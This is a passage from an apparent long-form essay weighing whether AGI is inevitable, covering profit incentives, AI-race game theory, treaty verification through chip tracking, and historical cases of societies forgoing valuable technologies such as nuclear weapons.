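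Profit will lead to AGI by this route only if companies don't face a long, expensive period of research with nothing to sell. Suppose that existing methods produce an excellent assistant and then stop improving, and that going further requires fifteen years of such research. A company interested only in profit might well stop at the assistant. We can't tell from rising revenue whether such a period lies ahead.

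In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", which he equates with recursive self-improvement, the process behind Good's "intelligence explosion". He writes that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. If he is right, at least one leading developer thinks it needs more advanced technology to keep the profits it already has. But this pressure comes from competition, so it would be much weaker if every developer had to stop at the same point.

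### When investors change their minds

Companies are building data centres because they and their investors expect future profits. Those expectations can change quickly. In late October 2026, Alphabet's shares fell 13% in one day after it reported its results. The company had admitted that searches using its AI Mode earned less from advertising than ordinary searches. People may find the AI answers more useful, but a technology that benefits its users more doesn't necessarily earn its owner more money.

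The same month, some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, as *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports. In a November Bank of America survey, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the big data-centre companies to announce a cut in capital spending within six months. In December, news of OpenAI's shortfall contributed to a 5.2% fall in South Korea's main share index, according to NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check*.

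Investors are still eager to put money into AI. Anthropic's share sale raised $81 billion, the most on record, and by early December the shares were trading 45% above their offer price.

The companies also depend on one another. Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) reports that seven technology companies agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's shares alongside the public sale. The seven include Google and Nvidia, and several of them sell chips or cloud services that Anthropic needs to expand. Everyone can profit from such investments while demand grows, but if demand disappoints, a supplier may lose both its customer and the value of its investment. Anthropic has signed agreements, some of them conditional, for up to $807 billion of computing power, chips and data centres over the coming decade, and OpenAI has committed to about $750 billion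 by 2030.

A collapse would make AGI less likely to come soon, but it would do less to prevent AGI from ever coming, because the chips and the published research would still exist and somebody could buy the data centres cheaply. The internet survived the crash in technology shares in 2000, although many of the companies that had promoted it failed. The profit argument therefore supports the claim that someone will eventually build AGI more strongly than it supports any claim about the date.

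### What a developer leaves out of its calculation

Profit explains why companies might build AGI even if doing so is bad for the world. Consider an example with invented numbers. A developer expects to earn $100 billion from a new system. The system also has a 5% chance of causing a $10 trillion loss to the world, of which the developer would bear 0.1%, or $10 billion. Its expected private cost is

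0.05 × $10 billion = $0.5 billion,

while the expected cost to everyone, including the developer, is

0.05 × $10 trillion = $500 billion.

The developer expects to gain $99.5 billion after accounting for its own share of the risk, so if it cares only about profit and no rule stops it, it will build. If nobody else benefits, the world can expect to lose $400 billion. This can happen even if nobody at the company is malicious or mistaken about the probabilities.

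The system could still be worth building. If it also brought its users $1 trillion in benefits, the expected gain to the world would be $600 billion. But the developer would make the same decision in both cases, because most of the benefits and nearly all of the losses fall on other people.

A law that made developers pay for the damage they cause could change the decision. If the developer had to bear a share s of the loss, it would no longer expect a profit once

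0.05 × s × $10 trillion > $100 billion,

which means once s was above 20%, or $2 trillion. The trouble is that the developer might not have $2 trillion. At its offer price, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion. A company that could lose $1.5 trillion at most would face an expected cost of $75 billion, so it would still expect to gain $25 billion by building, however much a court ordered it to pay. If the damage was bad enough, there might not be a court.

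Governments could deal with this before the damage happens. They might require developers to insure against the full loss, which would cost at least $500 billion here and make the project unprofitable. They could also require a licence or ban the system.

Disclosure to investors is a poor substitute for such rules. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the company says little about the risks to everyone else, and calls for a second kind of prospectus. An ordinary prospectus helps people decide whether to buy shares, which is little use to those who would bear part of the $10 trillion loss without owning any.

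A company can also care about more than profit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so it must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. It has delayed training a powerful model because of security concerns, which no company would do if it cared only about getting to market first. But this duty leaves its directors a lot of discretion. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will not slow frontier AI development on its own and wants the whole industry to slow down together. Anthropic's legal form also doesn't bind its competitors, who may be less cautious.

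### Whether profit can defeat a ban

In Borretti's description of the economic argument, refusing to build AGI is like asking people to leave a trillion-dollar bill on the ground. He replies, among other things, that people would not receive the money. He expects superintelligent machines to grow the economy explosively, but he also expects humanity to lose control of them and be crushed. If he is right, governments have an excellent reason to forbid superintelligence. But investors who disagree with him will still invest if they expect a profit.

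His other reply is that states already forbid many profitable things, including harmless ones such as building houses. A trillion dollars is a strong incentive to break the law, but a government can still enforce it. The argument from profit therefore depends on whether a developer could break the law and still collect the money.

Illegal drugs are the obvious example of profit beating prohibition. A small group can make them in a hidden laboratory and sell them for cash. Frontier AI is, for now, a very different business. Anthropic raises money on a public stock exchange, signs computing contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and has nearly 12,000 customers who each spend at least $100,000 a year. A company hiding from the authorities could hardly do any of this, and its largest customers would risk prosecution too.

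A ban can also deter developers without being certain to catch them. Suppose a project costs $100 billion up front and, if it succeeds, returns that money with a profit of another $100 billion. If the authorities shut it down before it earns anything, the developer loses the $100 billion it spent. With a probability q of being shut down, its expected profit in billions of dollars is

(1 − q) × 100 − q × 100,

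which is negative whenever q is above 50%. So a ban with a 60% chance of stopping any given project could keep a developer who cares only about profit from starting one, even without fines or prison sentences.

The size of the profit matters, as Barnett and colleagues argue. If success would bring a profit of $1 trillion instead of $100 billion, q would have to be above about 91%. A ban on an extremely valuable technology therefore needs much stricter enforcement than a ban on a moderately valuable one, but no finite profit makes a ban impossible to enforce. Prison sentences would make failure even worse for developers, but some might ignore the calculation because they want AGI for reasons other than money.

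Profit may do more to keep governments from passing a ban on AGI than to defeat a ban once it has passed. Head Topics reports that before Anthropic's share sale, the research firm Intropic estimated that index-tracking funds would buy about 28% of the shares on offer. Millions of people who never chose to invest in AI could therefore lose some of their savings if governments banned AGI. Governments would also give up tax revenue and growth, and the companies can spend part of their profits on lobbying. Governments could still forbid AGI, but they have reasons not to, especially if they believe another country would build it instead.

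## The argument that someone else will build it

A government that would prefer nobody built AGI may still let its companies build it, because it expects another country to do so anyway. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes this argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), where he calls the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". Most of the essay is about the dangers of AI and how to reduce them.

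1. The recipe for powerful AI is so simple that the technology almost emerges by itself from the right combination of data and computing power.
2. If one company doesn't build it, others will do so nearly as fast.
3. If every company in the democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would continue.
4. Powerful AI is so valuable that nobody could persuade those countries to stop, and nobody has a way to force them.
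5. Therefore, nobody can stop powerful AI.

Amodei uses "powerful AI" to mean a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work by itself for days or weeks. This is more demanding than most definitions of AGI, so if powerful AI is inevitable, AGI is too.

The argument that AGI is inevitable in the collective sense depends on the claim that nobody can persuade or force the authoritarian countries to stop. Amodei writes that he doesn't see how anyone could do this without a meaningful enforcement mechanism. No such mechanism exists today, but governments might be able to create one.

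His own proposal suggests that they could. He wants democracies to deny authoritarian countries advanced chips and the equipment for making them, which he thinks would hold those countries back for a few years and let democracies build more carefully. So the method for building AGI may be simple, but it requires scarce chips, and governments can influence who gets them. Amodei could reply that export controls only delay a rival, and that a few years' delay is little use to someone who wants AGI never to be built. Still, if a few countries can slow an unwilling rival by restricting its access to chips, countries that had agreed to stop building AGI might use chips to check on each other.

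### Why careful developers take risks

People can expect a race without believing that the developers are greedy or reckless. In "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a thousand fish farms on one lake. Each would make $1,000 a month in clean water, but the waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month, so none of them makes any money. If every farm runs a filter that costs $300 a month, each makes $700. But a farmer who switches off his filter saves $300 and loses only $1 to his own waste, so he makes $999 while the others make $699. The others have the same incentive, so they switch off their filters too, until nobody makes any money.

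Alexander calls the force behind such outcomes Moloch, after a god in a poem by Allen Ginsberg. All the farmers would be better off under an enforced rule that kept the filters on, so the example shows why voluntary restraint fails but doesn't show that a rule would fail too.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a mathematical model of a similar trap, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The model has these variables:

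- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and μ. A larger μ means that skill matters more compared with risk-taking.
- s is a team's level of precaution, from 0 for none to 1 for complete safety.
- e is the enmity between teams. It is 0 if a team doesn't care who wins, and 1 if a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI is safe with probability s, and otherwise it causes a disaster.

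Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no team could do better by changing its own choice alone. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses s = μ/(en) whenever en is greater than μ. The probability of disaster is then

1 − μ/(en).

In the model in "Racing to the Precipice", enmity measures how much each team minds another team winning, on a scale from 0 to 1. Every team takes full precautions if enmity multiplied by the number of teams is no greater than μ, which measures how much capability matters, relative to skipping precautions, in deciding who wins. If μ is 2, five teams with an enmity of 1 have a 60% chance of disaster. Halving their enmity cuts this to 20%, and with only two teams there is no risk even if enmity is 1.

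Knowing more about the teams' capabilities usually makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ still at 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and about 42% if each also knows the other's. A team has a reason to cut corners on safety if it knows it is weak, or if it is leading and knows that a rival is close behind. When both enmity and μ are low, however, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own. Adding teams usually increases the danger, but it can reduce it if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and they are less likely to win against many rivals.

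The model is useful for studying how competition affects safety, but it can't show that AGI is inevitable, because it assumes that some team will build it. Teams choose only how carefully to build. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, point out that the model leaves out the incentives behind the decision to invest. Their own model, written for the research organisation RAND, has a similar limit. Two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated pace, and exactly one is guaranteed to develop AGI.

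### A game in which players can hold back

To find out whether countries would refrain from building AGI, we need a game in which they can. Suppose two countries each decide whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1.

A country gains 1 by racing, whatever its rival does. So both race and get 2 each, when they would have got 3 each if neither had raced. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* observes that people who say "they" will build AGI if "we" don't are describing a game with this structure.

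Now suppose that if either country races, or both do, there is a probability q of a disaster that leaves each country with −10 instead of its usual payoff. A country that races alone can then expect

4 × (1 − q) − 10 × q = 4 − 14q.

The same calculation gives the other payoffs:

| A country's choice | If its rival holds back | If its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 1 − 11q |
| Race | 4 − 14q | 2 − 12q |

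Once q is above 1/14 (about 7%), racing alone is worth less than 3, so a country does better by holding back if its rival also holds back. But if the rival races, racing is still better, because 2 − 12q is greater than 1 − 11q for any q below 1. The rival has already exposed both countries to the danger, so holding back only gives up the chance of winning. This is an assurance game, in which each player prefers to cooperate if confident that the other will, and to defect if not.

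How confident a country needs to be depends on the danger. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is the better choice when

p > (1 − q)/(13q).

If the chance of disaster is 10%, p has to be above 69%. If it is 20%, p only has to be above 31%, so countries need less trust to avoid a more dangerous race.

The 7% threshold comes from invented payoffs, and different payoffs would change it a lot. If racing alone were worth 20 instead of 4, holding back would be the best response to a rival's restraint only if the chance of disaster were above 57%. If the disaster were worth −100 instead of −10, a chance of about 1% would be enough. Two governments could therefore agree on the probability of disaster and still behave differently because they weigh winning against survival differently.

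### People who race without a reason to

Katja Grace, the lead author of the AI Impacts survey, argued in Time in 2023 that AI is unlike a classic arms race. A country that builds more weapons than its rival can win a war, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself. She compares the developers to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully, but one person decides to sprint because someone else might, and because he thinks he would sprint more carefully than they would.

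Grace lists several factors that affect whether hurrying is worthwhile, including how much safety a slower pace buys, how bad it is to come second, and how much the danger rises when another party speeds up. The last of these could change the two-country game, which assumed that two racers are no more dangerous than one. Suppose instead that one racer creates a 10% chance of disaster and two create a 20% chance. If the rival races, holding back is worth 1 − 1.1 = −0.1, while racing is worth 2 − 2.4 = −0.4. Holding back is then the better choice whatever the rival does. (With these payoffs, this holds whenever the chance of disaster with two racers is above 17.5%.)

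In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) distinguishes what people are doing from what is in their interest to do. If chess champions play chess at an event where all the prizes are for checkers, the event is not a chess tournament, however hard they play. She also imagines cities hurrying to bring wooden horses inside their own walls before enemy cities do. Nobody knows whether a horse contains treasure or enemy agents, so a city would be foolish to pull one in merely because the others are.

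This is a strong objection to inferring from AI companies' behaviour that racing must be rational. But for predicting whether somebody will build AGI, behaviour matters more than incentives, because a company that races by mistake can still build it. Grace's distinction matters for inevitability in the collective sense, because a company racing by mistake might stop if someone explained the mistake, whereas one in a true prisoner's dilemma would gain nothing by stopping alone.

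Grace also notes that developers' payoffs can differ from everyone else's. A company could therefore be in a prisoner's dilemma while its government is in an assurance game. The government could then have a reason to restrain the company, as long as other governments restrained theirs.

### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence also imply that the race would be disastrous for the countries in it. These assumptions, which they accept for the sake of argument, are that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and know this.

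A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have a reason to attack the project before it succeeded. Katzke and Futerman think a country could avoid this danger only if its rivals didn't understand what it was building, if it could keep the work secret, or if its rivals thought they could win. But if they could win, the country's own victory would be far from certain. This is a problem for Amodei, who wants democracies to use their lead to build more carefully, because a larger and more obvious lead would give China more reason to end it by force.

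Winning the race would bring its own dangers. A system that could defeat the armies of other great powers could also overpower the country that built it, and a race leaves less time to make sure that it won't. Even if the system obeyed its operators, they would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over other countries, so an American project meant to defend liberal democracy might end it.

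Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", another name for an assurance game. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should cooperate if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will too. But this threshold is low because of the payoffs they chose, so someone who thinks winning alone would be worth far more than 2 has no reason to accept it.

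Another of their examples shows how a country could race despite the danger. Suppose the United States believes that if it builds superintelligence, it has a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also believes that if it stops, China has a 20% chance of building superintelligence, and it regards every outcome in which China does so as equally catastrophic. A government that cares only about survival will go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%. But if an agreement reduced the chance of China going ahead to 5%, the same government would do better to stop.

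The critique works best against people who expect a decisive military advantage. Someone who expects AGI to make countries richer gradually, as electricity did, could want their country to lead without expecting that to provoke a war. Katzke and Futerman write that the advantage from AGI might come from spreading it through the economy rather than building it first. Their argument is therefore stronger for superintelligence than for AGI.

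### What the disaster would have to cost

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad a catastrophe would have to be for states to prefer a moratorium on superintelligence. In its model, racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers. The harm from a catastrophe, C, is measured on a scale where winning safely is worth 1.

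If two states are equally capable, the winner gains everything, and technological uncertainty is fairly low, the formulas imply that both states will race when C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in an assurance game, and above 8.9 each will pause whatever the other does. Doubling the uncertainty lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then gives a less reliable advantage. If one state is far enough ahead, it may prefer to pause while the other races in the hope of overtaking it.

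In a RAND publication, Abraham and colleagues find that cooperation becomes more stable when the perceived risks of acceleration exceed the advantage of being first, although countries may still race. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, similarly reports that adding the cumulative risk of catastrophe to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

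Roussel and colleagues do not show that states could give up superintelligence for good. In their equations, one of the two states still wins safely after both have paused, so their "moratorium" is a slower and safer way to build superintelligence. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which in October 2025 called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. That affiliation is relevant when judging the paper's claim that conditions for a moratorium are getting closer, but it is no reason to reject the mathematics, which anyone can check.

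### Who would have to agree

Borretti questions whether something so centralised could be inevitable. He counts two companies at the frontier, both in the same city, and thinks only the United States and China are in the race. By comparison, Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all once wanted nuclear weapons, and even North Korea built them. Borretti also considers the objection that China will build superintelligence if America doesn't. He replies that the Chinese can understand the danger as well as anyone, and that neither country has an interest in destroying itself.

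If he is right about the number of countries, a two-player game is a reasonable approximation, and few countries would need to sign an agreement. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2020 study that counted 72 AGI research projects in 37 countries. Several belonged to people who dismissed safety concerns. Most probably had no chance of reaching the frontier, but some might try again if the leaders stopped and the work became cheaper.

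Borretti also observes that researchers keep moving between the leading companies, which adopt the same methods at about the same time. He offers this as evidence that few people are involved, but it equally supports Amodei's claim that others would follow nearly as fast. A researcher whose company gave up on AGI could take what she knew to a competitor. A law that applied to every company in the country would remove that option.

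Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing. At least in public, it does not obviously talk or act as though it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. The United States has also allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be strange if the two countries were racing. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that American-linked people and organisations have constructed and promoted almost the entire story of a Chinese race to superintelligence.

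There is some evidence that China is racing. Roussel and colleagues mention that Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, though one company's plan is not national policy. But Amodei's argument depends only on the weaker claim that China would continue after the democracies had stopped, and it could do that without racing. The doubts about whether China is racing are therefore a better reason for Americans not to hurry than for thinking that China would stop if Americans stopped.

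### When countries disagree about the danger

Both countries in the earlier game knew the probability of disaster. Abraham and colleagues also assume that everyone perceives the risks the same way, and Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs to future work. But Rendall and colleagues point out that even people trying to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe.

Suppose one country puts the chance of disaster at 20% and the other at 3%. By its own estimate, the confident country would get 4 − 0.42 = 3.58 from racing alone, more than the 3 it would get from mutual restraint, so it will race whatever the other does. The worried country expects this. It would much prefer that neither country raced, but it races too because it expects −0.4 from racing and −1.2 from holding back.

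The worried country can change the other's decision without convincing it of the danger, by adding a penalty for racing or a reward for restraint worth more than 0.58. It might threaten to cut off the supply of chips, for example, or offer a share of the benefits from other kinds of AI. This would be harder with a government that values winning so highly that nobody could offer enough to compensate it for holding back.

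The confident country could also be the United States. President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and Rendall and colleagues write that his administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would have the goals its makers intended. Borretti replies that China can understand the danger "if we can", but that doesn't help much if the US government doesn't believe in the danger.

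Roussel and colleagues think that opinion is moving towards caution. They point out that 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI in November 2023, and that several governments later set up institutes to study AI safety. They also cite a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it was shown to be safe and controllable. These are signs of concern, but none required a government to give up anything as valuable as AGI. Most of the official actions they cite date from 2023 and 2024, before Trump returned to office.

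### Catching a country that cheats

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes an opponent of restraint who thinks that "there is no pause button" and that compliance with a treaty would be nearly impossible to enforce. How much this matters depends on what each country would gain by cheating. If both believe that the chance of disaster is 10%, neither gains by cheating, even if certain to go undetected, because racing alone is worth 2.6 and keeping the agreement is worth 3. Each only needs enough evidence to trust that the other shares this assessment. Katzke and Futerman therefore believe that verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

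A country that puts the chance of disaster at 3% is different, because it would gain by cheating successfully. Suppose that inspectors catch a cheat with probability d, and that the other country then starts racing too. Cheating is worth

(1 − d) × 3.58 + d × 1.64,

which is less than 3 once d is above about 30%. But if racing alone were worth 20 instead of 4, d would have to be above 92%. Inspectors would also have to catch the cheat early enough for the other country to catch up. The belief that the winner takes everything therefore makes an agreement much harder to enforce as well as less attractive to sign.

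Most proposals for verification rely on frontier AI needing enormous numbers of specialised chips in very large data centres. Katzke and Futerman argue that a country could use its own satellites and other intelligence to spot such a data centre being built, without asking permission or learning much it didn't already know. They would add outside auditors, protection for whistleblowers, and controls built into the chips.

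Satellites can find a data centre, but they can't show what it is computing. The same chips can train a new model or run an existing one for millions of customers. Yonadav Shavit's "What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?" (2023), named after a DeepMind model, proposes a way to tell the difference. Software on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the neural network it was working on. The developer would keep records of each training run, and inspectors would check whether those records explained the snapshots. Governments would also track chips from the factory onwards, to stop anyone from secretly collecting enough for a large training run.

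The main obstacle to arms control, according to the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, is that inspectors must see enough to be sure a country is complying, but not so much that they threaten its security. Katzke and Futerman expect this problem to defeat any attempt to control AI in general, because its military and civilian uses look alike and armies will use it widely. They are more hopeful about a treaty limited to superintelligence. A country could, for instance, keep its largest training centres apart from the computers that run its military systems, and open only the training centres to inspection. The model by Armstrong and colleagues suggests another reason to limit what inspectors learn, which is that countries that knew exactly how close their rivals were might take more risks if the agreement collapsed.

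These are still proposals. Roussel and colleagues list the lack of verification mechanisms as one of the practical obstacles to a moratorium. Rendall and colleagues leave open whether countries could verify an agreement and would accept the monitoring needed to do so. Katzke and Futerman think a lack of political will is a greater barrier than technology.

Even if inspection were perfect, countries would still have to decide how to respond to a violation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known advocate of halting AI development, has written that they should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre in an airstrike. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over seemingly harmless activity by a nuclear-armed rival. In an assurance game, a country can respond less drastically by starting to race again. This threat is believable because a country's best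 response to a rival that races is to race too, and it should deter a rival that fears the race. It would do little to deter a small group that expected to finish before anyone noticed.

### Better algorithms

Counting chips works as a means of control only while building AGI requires many of them. Katzke and Futerman concede that control would become harder if developers learned to spread one training run over many sites, or if better algorithms greatly reduced the computing power required. Rendall and colleagues think that, in the long run, better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

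If algorithms kept improving at the threefold yearly rate Aschenbrenner estimated, a system that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 in five years and two in ten years. Nobody knows whether the trend could last that long, and it would probably slow down if governments stopped frontier training, since researchers learn a lot by training large models. But even if the required computing power only halved each year, the same system would need about 100 chips after a decade.

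Countries could respond by inspecting smaller and smaller data centres, until they had to watch every university and medium-sized company. They could also restrict research on algorithms, but this would be much harder to check than data centre construction, because a few people can do some of the research on ordinary computers and carry the results across a border in their heads.

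## Whether societies have given up valuable technologies

Nobody knows whether countries could enforce a ban on AGI, but people have tried to hold back many other technologies. From those attempts, Barnett and colleagues conclude that efforts to prevent a technology's development will fail if it offers quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages to whoever adopts it. Since people can easily give up a technology that has a good substitute, they think the true test is one that nothing else can replace. In their view, governments may delay such a technology or regulate its use, but cannot forgo it entirely.

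Nuclear weapons are the main example given of a valuable technology that societies did not give up. They are orders of magnitude more powerful than conventional weapons, and many countries built and stockpiled them despite international efforts to limit their spread. In the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, Catholic monarchies licensed and censored printers but failed to curb the growth of Protestantism. In the early nineteenth century, Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s, the United States classified strong encryption as a munition and promoted the Clipper Chip, which would have given the government access to encrypted messages. These efforts collapsed within five years as encryption software spread over the internet.

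Two well-known cases seem to contradict the rule. Many countries have restricted nuclear power, and nobody is known to have cloned a human being. Barnett and colleagues reply that people who give up nuclear power can use coal, gas or hydroelectricity, which work about as well and cost little more. They concede that cloning "appears to be a genuine counterexample", but consider it a weak one because cloning would take decades, if not centuries, to give a country a meaningful advantage, and has been feasible for only about one human generation.

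### Preventing a technology or stopping its spread

In all four failures, the technology already existed when governments tried to restrain it. Printing presses were running, British factories were using the machines, and the United States had dropped two atomic bombs. These governments were trying to stop a technology from spreading, whereas a ban on AGI would try to stop anyone from creating it. Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts argues in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that preventing innovation is much easier than preventing proliferation. Once a technology exists, people have the designs and skills to make it and can see what it is good for.

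AGI is somewhere in between. By most definitions nobody has built it yet, but several companies already have much of the equipment and knowledge they would need, and they expect large profits from the systems they sell today.

In both the British and American cases, a government was also trying to keep technology from people who wanted it. A French manufacturer had no reason to help Britain keep its machines at home. The failure of such controls shows how hard it is to restrain unwilling rivals, but it is weaker evidence about whether countries can restrain themselves when they all fear the same disaster.

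*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a treaty, cites the encryption controls as a precedent because they held back private companies' development and use of cryptography until 1996. That probably overstates their effect, since academic researchers had published the central ideas of modern encryption in the 1970s. But the controls may still have delayed products for years before they collapsed.

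Encryption is an uncomfortable precedent for AGI because a trained AI model, like encryption software, is a file that people can copy. A government that waited until somebody had released a dangerous model might be too late to stop it from spreading. *The Closing Window* (2026) therefore argues that governments that want to keep the option of restraint must also control weaker systems that people could modify into dangerous ones or use to build them.

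### Looking for successful restraint

Garrison Lovely reads the history more hopefully in *Human-level AI is not inevitable* (2025). In the opening, which he reproduces on his site Obsolete, he criticizes "effective accelerationists", who claim that AGI's inevitability follows from the second law of thermodynamics. Lovely replies that technology is the product of human choices and that, although powerful forces motivate those choices, people have shaped such forces before. A few cases of successful restraint would refute the accelerationists' claim that progress only ever goes in one direction. Barnett and colleagues make a narrower claim, so refuting it requires a case of restraint despite very strong temptation.

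Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, writes that the world "barely pursues any technologies" and lists many valuable ones that she guesses people have slowed drastically out of concern for safety or ethics. They include fracking, geoengineering, genetically modified food, recreational drugs and much medical research. For example, American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

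Grace also thinks that economic forces are weaker than people assume, even when nobody is holding a technology back. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to develop it as a drug until 1939, even though bacterial diseases killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. This is a good counterexample to the claim that people promptly develop whatever they can, but since they still developed penicillin within a generation, it does little to refute the claim that they eventually do.

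Grace runs AI Impacts, which has studied some of these cases in more detail. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where someone might have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but did not pursue it because of concerns about harm to others. The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking people and searching the literature, then chose promising ones to investigate. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three finished investigations and about a dozen plausible cases that the group had not examined.

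Heninger investigated nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials, and his colleague Rick Korzekwa drew lessons from the three cases in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* in April 2023. Geoengineering here means putting particles in the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. It could bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year for $1–10 billion a year, but opposition from climate scientists and activists has blocked even small experiments. In human challenge trials, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. These trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives, but the first covid trial of this kind took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

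Korzekwa concludes that social norms can overcome large incentives, especially when regulations back them up. For example, a drug company that infected volunteers without permission would risk far more than a fine. He also finds that small groups of scientists have great influence while a technology is young. Scientists avoided geoengineering research for decades, until the respected editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006. Within two years, the number of papers on the subject had risen more than twenty-fold.

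Korzekwa's main doubt is about who would have gained. An earlier vaccine would have been worth an enormous amount to the world, but it isn't clear that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more from it, so he can't say whether the temptation in these cases was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. This matters because Barnett and colleagues' rule concerns advantages to those who adopt a technology. When most of the benefit would go to other people, a company's restraint doesn't test the rule. A government's restraint is a better test, since governments bore much of the cost of the pandemic and still did not hurry the trials.

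### Nuclear weapons

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Four countries had them at the time. Nine have them now, although dozens have the money and skills to build them, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*

Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counts about 31 countries that at least explored the possibility of a nuclear weapons programme. Sixteen or seventeen launched one (two published summaries of his paper give different counts), and ten acquired deliverable weapons. Nine of the ten still have them, and the tenth, South Africa, dismantled its six bombs around 1990.

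These figures are a problem for Barnett and colleagues, whose own example of a technology with no substitute is nuclear weapons. About two-thirds of the countries that considered the bomb went without it. Barnett and colleagues could answer that some of those countries relied on an ally's bombs, which are a kind of substitute, and that others never had much need for the bomb. But *Reassessing Why States Build or Forgo Nuclear Weapons* (2021) examines countries that had many incentives to build or keep nuclear weapons and decided not to, and finds that no single theory of why states want the bomb can explain these decisions.

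No strong treaty forced states to refrain from building nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, was at first "more signal than barrier", according to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*. Some states continued to hedge, improving their nuclear capabilities without making a weapon. A country in that position can still decide to build one, so its restraint may not last.

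For someone who wants no AGI anywhere, even this record would be a failure. If 31 countries each independently held back with the frequency in Bleek's count, 21 out of 31, the probability that all of them did so would be

(21/31)^31,

or about six in a million. Countries do not really decide independently, since one country's bomb gives its enemies a reason to build their own, but restraint by most countries is plainly not enough.

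In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations, which would have put atomic energy in every country under an international authority. The United States offered to give up its bombs once the authority was in control. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, under which it would have had to accept the controls before the Americans disarmed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews what researchers have learned from the episode. A disruptive technology may briefly make ambitious proposals politically possible, though most still fail, and rivals are unlikely to think a plan fair if it locks in one country's lead. A treaty signed before anyone had AGI would avoid part of this problem, but the country with the best chips and models would still have a lead to protect.

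### Biological weapons

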